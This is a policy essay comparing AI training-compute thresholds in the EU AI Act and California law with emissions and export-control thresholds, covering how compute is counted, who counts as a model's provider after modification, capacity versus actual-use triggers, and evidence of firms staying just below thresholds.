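The total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It does not have to count synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because this may be indistinguishable from other public data. Suppose a training run takes 7 × 10^24 operations and generating private training data takes another 4 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer had published the data, the total for the same model would be 7 × 10^24,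 which is below the threshold.

Experiments do not count if their only product is knowledge for the researchers. A failed training run whose results the developer discards should therefore be exempt, though the Commission's list mentions only failed experiments with synthetic data. If the developer resumes training from a saved copy, the compute used to produce that copy counts. Safety tests and separate models that score answers during training are also exempt. These exclusions seem sensible, since counting every experiment would add much of a laboratory's research compute to the total for whichever model it released next.

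The treatment of distillation is harder to defend. A developer that distills a small "student" model from a larger "teacher" does not count the compute used to train the teacher. The student's total could therefore be far below 10^25 operations even if the teacher was trained with 6 × 10^25. If the same company owns both, the guidelines can be read two ways, because they also treat whatever a provider develops from its main training run as the same model. Under that rule, the student would carry the same duties as the teacher.

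California's definition, as quoted by the California Department of Technology, is much shorter. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If later modifications didn't count, a developer could stop the main run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and label the remaining training as something else. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, failed runs or distillation.

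### Who is responsible after a modification

Suppose company A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, and company B, an unrelated firm, trains it further and sells the result in Europe. The Commission treats B as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it sets a threshold for the compute used in the modification at a third of the original training compute, or 2 × 10^25 operations in this example.

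If B uses 10^24 operations to modify the model, it normally has none of a model provider's duties. If it uses 2.5 × 10^25, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission. B's technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification, but B must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the whole modified model.

If B does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces A's figure with the legal threshold of 10^25, so the cutoff for B's modification is a third of that, about 3.3 × 10^24. A modification of 5 × 10^24 would then make B a provider, although it would not if B knew A's true figure. B therefore has a stronger reason to ask for the figure than A has to provide it.

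The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. By the usual rule of thumb, compute is six times the number of parameters times the amount of data. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so it exceeds the one-third threshold roughly when it uses more than a third as much data as the original training.

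This criterion is a poor test of danger, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the criterion forward-looking. But the criterion is indicative, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the underlying assessment as case by case. The Commission could therefore hold B responsible for a small change with large effects, but B would have little warning.

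REACH has a clearer rule for modifications. A paint maker that buys registered substances and mixes them is a downstream user and does not have to register anything. If it makes them react to form a new substance, it becomes a manufacturer and starts counting its tonnage of that substance from zero. Chemists can usually tell whether a reaction has produced a new substance, but AI evaluators have no comparable test for a new model.

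California's law leaves a gap in the same example. If A itself adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and A has a frontier model. If B adds them, the total is the same, but A used only 6 × 10^25 and B only 5 × 10^25. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. On a plain reading neither company qualifies, much as neither solvent importer has to register. A court might instead add A's compute to B's, because the definition of a frontier model counts the original run.

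### Affiliates and joint projects

The gap would be easier to exploit if A and B had the same parent. SB 53's revenue test includes affiliates, but the law has no such provision for compute. The vetoed SB 1047 handled this better by defining a "person" to include joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). California could adopt that wording or apply its existing definition of an affiliate to compute as well as revenue.

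SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, at 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost of $10 million. This threshold would not have covered B in the example, because it applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and A's model was below 10^26 operations.

In the EU, splitting the work changes less, because compute is counted per model and includes work done on the provider's behalf. If company A pays company B to develop a model and A then sells it, A is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Under REACH, by contrast, a contractor that makes a chemical to another firm's instructions must normally register it, even though the other firm sells it. The AI rule seems right for models, because the company that releases a model decides who can use it and can usually withdraw access later.

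### Estimating the total

The Commission allows any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and describes two. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

The other method starts from the model's design and, for many language models, uses the rule of thumb above.

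Company A could use either the design method or the hardware method to calculate the 6 × 10^25 operations for its model. If the model has 500 billion parameters and A trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the design method gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25. If A used 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 88 days, each running at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, the hardware method also gives about 6 × 10^25.

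The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. The H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a developer that used the wrong peak speed could get a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of two, far more than the permitted error.

With a 30% margin of error, any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 leaves it uncertain whether a model is above the EU's threshold. For example, an estimate of 8 × 10^24 is consistent with a true figure of 1.04 × 10^25. The one-third rule combines two uncertain figures, the original developer's and the modifier's. Still, the 30% margin is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and American thresholds.

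### Checking the total

A REACH inspector can compare a company's tonnage with records held by its suppliers, its customers and the customs authorities, but these records don't always settle who is responsible. In another of ECHA's examples, a factory orders 8 tonnes from an EU distributor, which buys them from a foreign manufacturer that ships directly to the factory. The customs papers list the factory as the receiver, but ECHA considers the distributor the importer because it chose the foreign source. The factory can use its order to prove that the distributor is the importer.

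Compute leaves fewer records outside the company than chemicals do. If a developer rents chips, its supplier has billing records, but a developer that owns its data centres holds nearly all the evidence in its own logs. The EU guidelines require the developer to report its total compute to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the figure.

Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to check such claims. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, lists the office's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers took effect. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging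 Face break-in from a company blog post.

An inspector could get a rough upper limit on computation by counting chips. At full speed, A's 20,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in a year at 16-bit precision. That limit would rule out some false claims, but it would not show how much of the computation went into any one model. An invoice for toluene identifies the chemical, but a bill for chip time usually doesn't show whether the chips trained a model, answered customers' questions or ran a failed experiment.

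## Installed capacity or actual use as the trigger

The number of chips a developer has shows how much it could compute in a year, but not how much it actually did. Environmental regulators have long had to choose between measuring capacity and measuring use in the same way. Some rules depend on installed capacity, which is the most a plant's equipment could burn or produce. Others depend on what the plant actually burned or emitted.

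An official can read a boiler's capacity off its nameplate before anyone lights it, and the owner can't easily misstate it. But an idle boiler has the same capacity as one that runs day and night. Actual emissions track the harm better than capacity does, though nobody knows the total until the year is over, and the regulator has to rely largely on the plant's own records.

### The EU's 20-megawatt rule

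Plants in the EU's emissions trading system must surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent they emit. *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2024) covers a site that burns fuel if its total rated thermal input, the rate at which its equipment can take in energy as fuel, exceeds 20 megawatts. Several other industries have thresholds based on how much a plant could produce, such as 20 tonnes of glass a day.

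To find the total, the operator adds up the ratings of all the boilers, turbines, engines, furnaces and other units that burn fuel on the site, leaving out any below 3 MW. A site with two 9 MW boilers and a 3 MW dryer has a total of 21 MW and is covered. If the dryer were 2.9 MW, the total would be 18 MW and the site would not be covered. A site with only ten 2.9 MW boilers has a total of zero. But once a site is covered, its permit includes the small units too, so the operator needs allowances for their emissions.

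Suppose a hospital keeps a 25 MW gas boiler on standby and runs it for 200 hours a year, while a food factory runs an 18 MW gas boiler for 8,000 hours. Burning gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. The hospital is covered even though it emits 25 × 200 × 0.2 = 1,000 tonnes a year, while the factory is not covered despite emitting 18 × 8,000 × 0.2 = 28,800 tonnes.

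The directive lets member states correct the hospital's case, in several ways:

- They may exclude a site that emitted less than 25,000 tonnes in each of the previous three years and, if it burns fuel, is rated below 35 MW. The site must face other measures that cut emissions by an equivalent amount.
- They may exclude a site that emitted less than 2,500 tonnes in each of those years, without requiring equivalent measures.
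- They may exclude backup units that ran for no more than 300 hours in each of those years.
- They may exclude hospitals that take equivalent measures.

A site excluded for low emissions returns to the system if it reaches the relevant limit in any year. These tests of actual use only remove plants, so they don't bring in the food factory. A rule that also brought in busy small plants would require every small plant to calculate its emissions, and sparing them that work is one of the main advantages of a capacity threshold.

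The capacity rule could also reduce the financial reward for cutting emissions. Suppose a paper mill with 24 MW of gas boilers replaces a third of them with electric heat pumps. Its rating falls to 16 MW, which takes it out of the system. It no longer needs allowances, but it also stops receiving the free ones that the EU gives to many industrial plants. If the mill's emissions fell from 28,800 tonnes to 19,200 and its free allocation would have stayed at 22,000, leaving the system costs it the income from selling 2,800 spare allowances a year.

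Since a 2023 reform, member states have had to let such an operator stay in if its plant drops to 20 MW or below because it changed its production process to reduce emissions. The operator can stay until the end of the current five-year period or the next one, so a mill that made the change in 2027 could remain until 2030 or 2035. This seems a sensible fix, though a threshold based on emissions would have a similar problem, since cleaner plants would drop below that too.

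### The American reporting rule

EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme mostly uses actual emissions as the trigger. Under eCFR's *Subpart A—General Provision*, most kinds of site must report if they emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in a year. Some industries, including cement and oil refining, must report regardless of how much they emit.

EPA compared four thresholds in 2009 and chose 25,000 tonnes. It expected the programme to cover about 85% of American emissions at that level, partly through reports from fuel suppliers. A threshold of 1,000 tonnes would have meant about ten times as many reporters, many of them small businesses. A threshold of 10,000 tonnes would have roughly doubled the number of reporters but covered only 1% more of national emissions, while 100,000 tonnes would have left large gaps in the data for some industries. Most sites emitted much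 more or much less than 25,000 tonnes, so few owners would have trouble telling whether they were above or below the threshold.

The rule still uses capacity to spare small sites the calculation. EPA exempts a site whose only emissions come from burning fuel if its equipment is rated below 30 million British thermal units an hour, or about 8.8 MW. The agency's analysis found that such a site would not exceed 25,000 tonnes a year. This is consistent with the figure for ordinary bituminous coal, since a site at that limit burning it around the clock would emit about 24,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Capacity works well here because it exempts only sites that cannot reach the threshold, and the rest still have to calculate their emissions.

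A threshold based on actual use needs rules for sites whose output changes. A factory that adds a night shift must start reporting from the month in which the new hours, if continued to the end of the year, would take it over the threshold. It can stop only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes or three below 15,000, so one year of low emissions doesn't interrupt the data. Industry still had reasons to prefer this system. Air Products, an industrial gas company, supported using actual emissions in a comment that EPA (2014) reproduces, but asked for simpler ways to calculate them.

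Most companies in the programme may soon no longer have to report. About 8,200 large emitters report now, and EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 industry categories, according to E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*. The exception is oil and gas, where Congress required reporting in 2022. EPA (2026) explains in a fact sheet that companies in the other categories would file nothing for any year after 2024.

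EPA has not yet made a final decision. It moved the deadline for 2025 data from March to October 2026, then on 8 October postponed it again to 10 March 2027. Some states are setting up their own programmes. New York will require reports from sites that emit at least 10,000 tonnes a year, starting with 2026 emissions, according to Sidley's *New York is Latest State to Finalize Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rules*.

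### Potential to emit

American air permits combine the two measures in a figure called potential to emit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 204.560 Potential to Emit* defines it as the most a source could emit given its physical and operational design. Limits on the source, such as pollution controls or a cap on its hours, count only if a regulator can enforce them. For a source with no such limit,

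potential to emit (tons a year) = maximum pounds an hour × 8,760 ÷ 2,000,

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 2,000 converts pounds to American tons.

A boiler that can release 30 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour has a potential to emit of about 131 tons a year, which exceeds the usual 100-ton threshold for a major source. If it runs for only 2,000 hours a year, it releases 30 tons, but the threshold still applies to the 131 tons it could emit. If the owner accepts a permit that limits the boiler to 6,000 hours a year, its potential to emit falls to 90 tons without any change in how it operates.

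The presumption of constant use is deliberately pessimistic. Oregon's state guidance notes that most plants could never run at their full rate all year, because they stop for maintenance or can't sell that much of their product. But the presumption lets a regulator decide which permit a plant needs before it opens, without relying on a sales forecast. The table applies each method to the two gas boilers.

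| Method | 25 MW boiler, 200 hours a year | 18 MW boiler, 8,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| EU rule: more than 20 MW | Covered unless the member state excludes it | Not covered |
| US reporting rule: at least 25,000 tonnes emitted | Not covered (1,000 tonnes) | Covered (28,800 tonnes) |
| Potential to emit carbon dioxide, with no enforceable limit | 43,800 tonnes | 31,500 tonnes |

EPA presumes that emergency generators run 500 hours a year, because a full year of use is so unrealistic. BAAQMD, the air regulator for the San Francisco Bay Area, presumes 100 hours in its policy *Calculating Potential to Emit for Emergency Backup Power Generators* (2019). It argues that 500 hours, or nearly 21 days, is more than any site would need even in a long emergency, and that EPA was thinking of small sites with one generator.

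The assumed number of operating hours matters a great deal for a data centre, which may have dozens of diesel generators. Suppose a data centre has 40 that each release 25 pounds of nitrogen oxides an hour. Its potential to emit is 4,380 tons a year if they run for all 8,760 hours, 250 tons at the 500 hours EPA presumes, and 50 tons at the Bay Area's 100 hours. Only the Bay Area's figure puts the site below the 100-ton threshold.

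### From training runs to clusters

Training compute measures use. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had a training threshold, but it also had a capacity trigger. Heim and Koessler distinguish the two because the capacity trigger applied to merely possessing computing infrastructure. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. The rule covered only clusters whose chips were in one data centre and connected by a fast network.

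The order's two triggers are linked by simple arithmetic. At full speed, a cluster at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about 11.6 days. Real runs fall well short of full speed, and at 35% of peak this one would take 11.6 ÷ 0.35, or about 33 days.

A cluster of that size needs about 101,000 Nvidia H100s if their peak speed is measured at 16-bit precision, or about half as many at 8-bit. The order didn't specify a precision, so it was arguable whether clusters between those two sizes met the threshold.

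A cluster of 50,000 H100s would be below the capacity threshold by the 16-bit count, yet it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 67 days at 35% of peak. The training threshold would still apply to the resulting model. But an owner with 101,000 H100s would have to report them even if the chips were used only to answer users' questions. This case isn't rare, because answering questions with a widely used model can take several orders of magnitude more total compute than training it, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

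Reporting such a cluster would still be useful, because its owner could switch the chips to training at short notice. A regulator could treat the cluster much as air regulators treat a boiler. A cluster at the order's threshold could perform about 3.2 × 10^27 operations in a year at full speed, enough to train 31 models of 10^26 operations each, or 11 if it ran at 35% of peak speed. An owner that used the cluster only to serve customers could accept an enforceable limit on the size of any training run and so avoid the duties meant for developers. This limit would be harder to check than a cap on a boiler's hours, because a boiler has only one use and its fuel bills show roughly how long it ran.

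### Rules that count chips or megawatts

The EU's AI Act and the three American state laws have no trigger based on the capacity of a computing cluster. The capacity thresholds that apply to data centres mostly exist for other reasons. Since 2024 the EU has required data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, enough for roughly 400 H100s, to report their energy and water use every year. The rule covers thousands of ordinary data centres, and the reports don't show who is training AI models.

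Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025 to protect the state's power grid from sudden demand, sets conditions for new users that want to draw 75 MW or more. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and other equipment, 75 MW could support about 54,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The grid operator would learn of the site well before training began, but would have no reason to ask about the models. A company that generated all its own power off the grid could avoid the threshold. A power threshold also becomes less strict as chips improve. If the next chips perform twice as many operations per watt, a 37.5 MW site could do the same work without reaching the threshold.

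Other rules set thresholds for individual chips. The main performance threshold in the American export controls of October 2023 was equivalent to about 300 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, just below the 312 trillion of an A100. Such a threshold is easy to check against a data sheet, but it doesn't measure how many chips a buyer connects. Several slower chips can do the work of a fast one, though less efficiently.

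The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under monitoring, and would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s running at 35% of peak would need nearly six years to reach that limit, so a single unmonitored cluster could hardly break the ban. But the monitoring would also cover any university or company with more than two standard eight-chip servers. It could also miss a developer that spread its work over many small clusters, unless inspectors tracked the chips themselves.

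For the present laws, a much higher capacity threshold would be enough. Reaching 10^26 operations within a year takes at least 3,200 H100s running at full speed with 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1,600 with 8-bit. A state could exempt any developer whose owned and rented chips total fewer than that, as EPA exempts small boilers, and require the rest to keep records of their large training runs. The cutoff would have to fall as chips became faster, and a developer could still stay below it by spreading a run over several years. But a data centre takes many months to build, so a regulator that also required notice of large new clusters would usually learn of them well before anyone trained a model on them.

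## Staying just below a threshold

Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory that releases 12 tons of toluene a year is a "major source" of hazardous air pollution. The threshold is 10 tons a year of any one listed pollutant, or 25 tons of all of them combined. A factory below both thresholds is an "area source" and has much lighter duties.

The factory's owner has four ways to get below 10 tons. He can switch to a glue with less solvent and release 8 tons. He can divide the factory on paper between two companies, though the common-control test is meant to prevent that. He can falsely report 9.5 tons and hope that nobody measures. Or he can accept a permit that limits the factory's hours so that it can't release more than 9.9 tons.

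Splitting the factory and under-reporting defeat the purpose of the law, because the neighbours are still exposed to all 12 tons. A real reduction serves that purpose, unless the new glue contains an unlisted solvent that is just as harmful. A binding cap works as well as a real reduction if the factory keeps to it and somebody can verify that it does, but this has proved harder than it sounds.

### Synthetic minor permits

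A plant that could exceed a major-source threshold but accepts a cap that keeps it below is called a synthetic minor source. The threshold for a single hazardous pollutant is 10 tons a year. If a plant can emit 5 pounds an hour and may run all 8,760 hours of the year, its potential to emit is 5 × 8,760 ÷ 2,000 = 21.9 tons, so it is a major source. If it accepts a cap of 3,900 operating hours a year, its potential to emit falls to 5 × 3,900 ÷ 2,000 = 9.75 tons, which is below the threshold.

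The plant then avoids the standards for major sources, which EPA bases on the best-controlled plants in each industry. It may not have to change anything in return. A plant that works two eight-hour shifts on weekdays, 48 weeks a year, runs only 3,840 hours.

Such caps are common. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021) counts 27,498 synthetic minor sources and 12,282 major sources in 2019, across all types of regulated air pollutant. More than two-thirds of the sources that could exceed a threshold had therefore accepted a cap to stay below it.

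A cap counts only if a regulator can enforce it, both legally and in practice. EPA used to insist that the federal government and private citizens be able to enforce it too. In 1995 a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that the agency had not explained why this made caps more effective. EPA (2023) describes the policy it has followed since, which accepts a cap that only the state can enforce, provided that the permit specifies three things:

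- a technically accurate limit, and the equipment it applies to
- the period over which the limit applies
- how to determine compliance, including monitoring and records.

The margin in the example is so small that a slight error in the emission rate could put the plant over the threshold without its operator knowing. If the plant actually emits 5.2 pounds an hour, it emits 10.1 tons in 3,900 hours, which makes it a major source.

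If the cap applied to each calendar year, the plant could run for 3,900 hours between July and December and another 3,900 between January and June, emitting 19.5 tons in twelve months without breaking its permit. EPA's guidance therefore calls for a rolling total, with the plant adding up the latest twelve months at the end of every month.

A permit that only limits emissions to less than 249 tons a year fails the third condition, because an inspector can't measure a year's emissions during a visit. A federal court held in 1988 that such blanket limits are not enforceable in practice. Limits on operating hours or production are easier to check, because an inspector can use a meter or a sales ledger.

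### What the auditors found

The inspector general's 2021 audit checked permits against this guidance. The auditors chose Colorado and Oklahoma, which have many synthetic minor gas facilities. They randomly selected eight facilities in each state from those with emissions at or above 80% of a threshold. The 16 facilities had 30 permits containing 523 limits.

Of the 30 permits, 23 did not fully follow the guidance. For 96 of the limits, neither the permit nor its supporting file contained enough information to check the figure (the audit's summary gives slightly different totals). For 55 limits, the permit did not require enough monitoring to show that pollution controls were working as well as the calculation assumed.

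One facility would have released 1,127 tons of volatile organic compounds a year without controls. Its permit assumed that a combustion device would destroy 95% of them, leaving 56 tons, which is below the 100-ton threshold. The device has to destroy just over 91% to stay below the threshold. An earlier EPA study of eight sites had found a device of this type destroying only 60% at one of them, and at that rate the facility would release about 450 tons. Colorado officials replied that companies' field tests showed 95% destruction most of the time.

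The two states had inspected all 16 facilities on schedule. But most of the permits that relied on these devices only required checks that a pilot light was burning and no smoke was visible. A device can pass both checks and still destroy much less than 95% of the fumes. Better monitoring is difficult because many gas sites are remote and have no power supply for the instruments.

The audit covers one industry in two states, so it doesn't give a national failure rate, and it examined permits rather than measuring emissions. Its appendix summarises a 2018 study in which the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit, examined emissions records as well as permits for 21 American wood-pellet plants. The study found that seven plants had exceeded their limits and another four had permits without the necessary pollution controls. Many of the plants had only a blanket limit just below the 250-ton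 threshold.

EPA's headquarters and regional offices didn't routinely review these permits. Staff in the region that includes Colorado told the auditors that minor sources, synthetic or not, were not their responsibility. In a later audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that EPA had not made sure that two large air agencies knew which of their synthetic minor sources were high emitters.

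### "Once in, always in"

A plant can accept a cap before the strict standards start to apply to it. EPA has changed its position several times on whether a plant can also accept one afterwards, once it has installed the controls.

In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency decided that a plant had until the first compliance date of a standard to get below the threshold. If it was still a major source on that date, the standard applied permanently, a policy known as "once in, always in". Suppose a plant would release 40 tons of a pollutant without controls, and the standard makes it install equipment that removes 95%, leaving 2 tons. If the plant could then escape the standard by accepting a cap of 9.9 tons, it could turn the equipment down to remove only 76%. Its emissions would rise to 9.6 tons, nearly five times as much, and still be below the threshold.

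Companies complained that the policy gave them no reason to cut further, because a plant that switched to a solvent-free process and emitted almost nothing had the same duties as before. They also pointed out that the Clean Air Act defines a major source by what it emits or could emit, and sets no date after which a source's status is fixed. EPA proposed changes in 2003 and 2007 but did not adopt them.

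The first Trump administration accepted the companies' reading and withdrew the policy in January 2018. EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) then added that reading to the regulations, so a major source may leave the category at any time by bringing its actual and potential emissions below the thresholds.

Under President Biden, EPA proposed in 2023 that a plant could leave the major-source category only if it kept its controls or installed equally effective ones. EPA never finalized that part of the proposal. Its *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024) covered only the standards EPA had used to meet a specific Clean Air Act duty on seven persistent pollutants, including mercury and PCBs. Plants subject to those standards had to keep following them even if they left the category.

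Congress passed a resolution cancelling the 2024 rule, and President Trump signed it on 20 June 2025. The office of Senator Curtis, the resolution's sponsor, argued that the rule punished companies with permanent red tape however much they invested in cutting emissions. Environmental Defense Fund replied in *House Votes to Undo Industrial Air Pollution Protections* that the strict standards are often why a plant is below the threshold. EPA restored the 2020 text in January 2026. Because Congress used the Congressional Review Act, the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorises it. The 2020 rule still faced a lawsuit in early 2026, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*.

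### How much would emissions rise?

EPA's 2020 estimates suggest a small national effect. The agency reviewed the permits of 69 plants that had left the category since January 2018. It found that 68 still had to use the controls or practices they had used before, and that only one might increase its emissions.

EPA had to rely on assumptions for plants that might leave the major-source category later. Its fact sheet on the 2020 rule estimates that about a third of the 7,183 major sources were already emitting less than 75% of the threshold amounts. If all of those left, they would save $90.6 million a year after the first year, or roughly $38,000 each. If regulators let them turn down their controls, about 130 plants could increase their emissions by a total of 900 to 1,260 tons a year, or about 7 to 10 tons per plant. In another scenario, plants just above the thresholds cut their emissions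 in order to leave, and the total fell by about 180 tons.

The review of the 69 plants is reassuring but not conclusive. EPA read the plants' permits but did not measure their emissions, and the inspector general's audit the following year showed that a permit may be a poor guide to what a plant emits. The first plants to leave may have had the least to change. The national total also doesn't show local effects, and an extra 10 tons of a carcinogen matters a great deal to people living nearby.

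The 2023 proposal looks like the best of these rules. It would have let plants escape the duties of a major source as long as they kept their emission reductions. If 68 of 69 plants were doing so anyway, the condition would have been a small burden on them.

Compute thresholds have a built-in version of "once in, always in." The operations used to train a model can't be undone, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays above that line. A developer can get back below the threshold only by training a different model or persuading legislators to raise it.

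### How researchers detect bunching

Economists call an unusually large number of firms just below a threshold "bunching". To measure it, they sort firms by size into narrow bins and count the firms in each. They then fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins near the threshold, and use the curve to estimate how many firms those bins would contain if the threshold didn't exist.

Suppose the curve predicts 40 plants emitting between 9 and 10 tons and 35 emitting between 10 and 11, but the actual counts are 70 and 12. The excess below the threshold is

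(70 − 40) ÷ 40 = 0.75,

or 75% more plants than expected. The 23 plants missing from the bin above suggest where most of the extra ones came from.

Rounding can be mistaken for threshold avoidance, because legislators tend to choose round numbers and people filling in forms tend to round. One check is to look for similar clusters at round numbers with no legal significance. Another is to compare places with different thresholds. The Clean Air Act lowers its usual 100-ton threshold to 50, 25 or 10 tons for some pollutants in areas with severe smog. If plants cluster just below 25 tons only where that is the threshold, rounding can't be the reason.

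Missing data are a worse problem for the Toxics Release Inventory. Factories below its threshold don't file reports, so researchers can't count how many are just under it. When a factory disappears from the register, it may have closed, stopped using the chemical, cut its use by a few pounds or just stopped filing. *Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds* (Bennear 2005) studies Massachusetts, where factories that use enough of a toxic chemical must also pay fees and draw up plans to use less. In a 2008 article, Bennear estimated that up to 40% of the fall in reported releases there could be due to factories dropping below the reporting threshold. Some of those factories had probably cut their use substantially, but researchers can't tell from the register how many.

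Even a clear cluster of firms just below a threshold doesn't show whether they limited their emissions or misreported them. Synthetic minor permits produce such clusters by design, since a plant has no reason to accept a cap of 60 tons when a cap of 99 would also keep it below the threshold. To distinguish real limits from false reports, researchers need a measurement that the firms don't control.

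The most persuasive environmental study avoids part of this difficulty. In Massachusetts, the party responsible for a hazardous-waste spill must hire a licensed contractor to score its severity, and the score determines how closely the government oversees the clean-up. *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation* (Marion and West, 2023) found substantial bunching just below the scores that bring closer oversight. The waste is already in the ground when it is scored, so the most likely explanation is that contractors score leniently for the clients who pay them. This favouritism was stronger in disadvantaged neighbourhoods and was associated with worse clean-ups.

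There is little evidence from outside Massachusetts. Economists have begun to look for bunching in air permits, where consultants usually calculate what a plant could emit, but there is no settled estimate of how common it is. The Massachusetts result may not apply to thresholds measured in tons or pounds, because a contractor's score leaves more room for judgement than a fuel bill.

### Chips designed to fit the export limits

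Bunching in AI chips is visible without fitting a curve. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached two limits, one on computing speed and one on the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the first and, at 600 gigabytes a second, just reached the second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a version of the H100 with slower data exchange, called the H800. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

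In October 2023, the government dropped the limit on data exchange and instead scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. The strictest controls started at 4,800 and a lower tier at 2,400, with additional limits for small, dense chips. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, about 1% below the lower tier.

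The evidence is clear because the original chips were already on sale, so anyone could compare the two versions, and because Nvidia openly said it had designed the new ones to comply. The new chips were slower in the way the rule measured, so this was neither splitting nor under-reporting.

Redesigned chips defeated the rule to different degrees, depending on what they gave up. The A800 kept all of the A100's computing speed, so a Chinese developer lost relatively little by using it. The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed, a serious handicap for training. But its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good for running models that answer users' questions, and the score barely reflected that use.

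Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would control exports of the new one the next day. But the government didn't require a licence for the H20, one of Nvidia's redesigned chips, until April 2025, and that summer it agreed to grant licences in return for a share of the revenue.

### Do developers size training runs to a threshold?

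There is no well-documented case of a developer keeping a training run below 10^25 or 10^26 operations to avoid a law, but the incentive certainly exists. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, compares compute thresholds with American banking rules that get stricter as a bank grows. Banks generally want to grow, so a size threshold discourages something they want. Developers already try to use less compute because it costs money, and a compute threshold gives them one more reason to do so.

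For the same reason, avoidance is hard to prove. The article cites a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. Cohere had good commercial reasons to build it, and the EU's systemic-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone. A small, efficient model is therefore not evidence that its developer was avoiding regulation.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. OpenAI is unlikely to have done this to stay below a legal threshold, because no American law then applied a 10^26 threshold to training. President Trump had already revoked the federal order, and California's law was not yet in force. Epoch's much more plausible explanation was that OpenAI got better returns by spending more on the later stages of training a smaller model.

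The two explanations predict different patterns. If developers are only saving money, training runs of every size should use less compute than they otherwise would. If they are avoiding a law, runs should cluster just below its threshold and leave a gap just above it, and both should appear after legislators announce the figure. The cluster should also move if the threshold does, so researchers would have a good natural experiment if Congress replaced the states' 10^26 threshold with 10^25.

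There are currently too few models for a convincing test of bunching below a threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models above 10^25 at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10^26. Its data from 2017 to 2023 imply that each tenfold range of compute contained a broadly similar number of models, which could serve as the smooth curve expected without bunching. If a tenfold range contains 20 models, about three should fall between 7 × 10^25 and 10^26. Chance alone would produce six or more about one time in ten, so finding six would not be convincing evidence of bunching.

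The data have other weaknesses. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models, which includes a model if it is heavily cited, widely used or cost more than $1 million to train, among other criteria. Smaller models are therefore more likely to be missing, which would distort the curve. Many of the compute figures are also estimates by outsiders. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, a model listed at 9 × 10^25 could easily be above the threshold.

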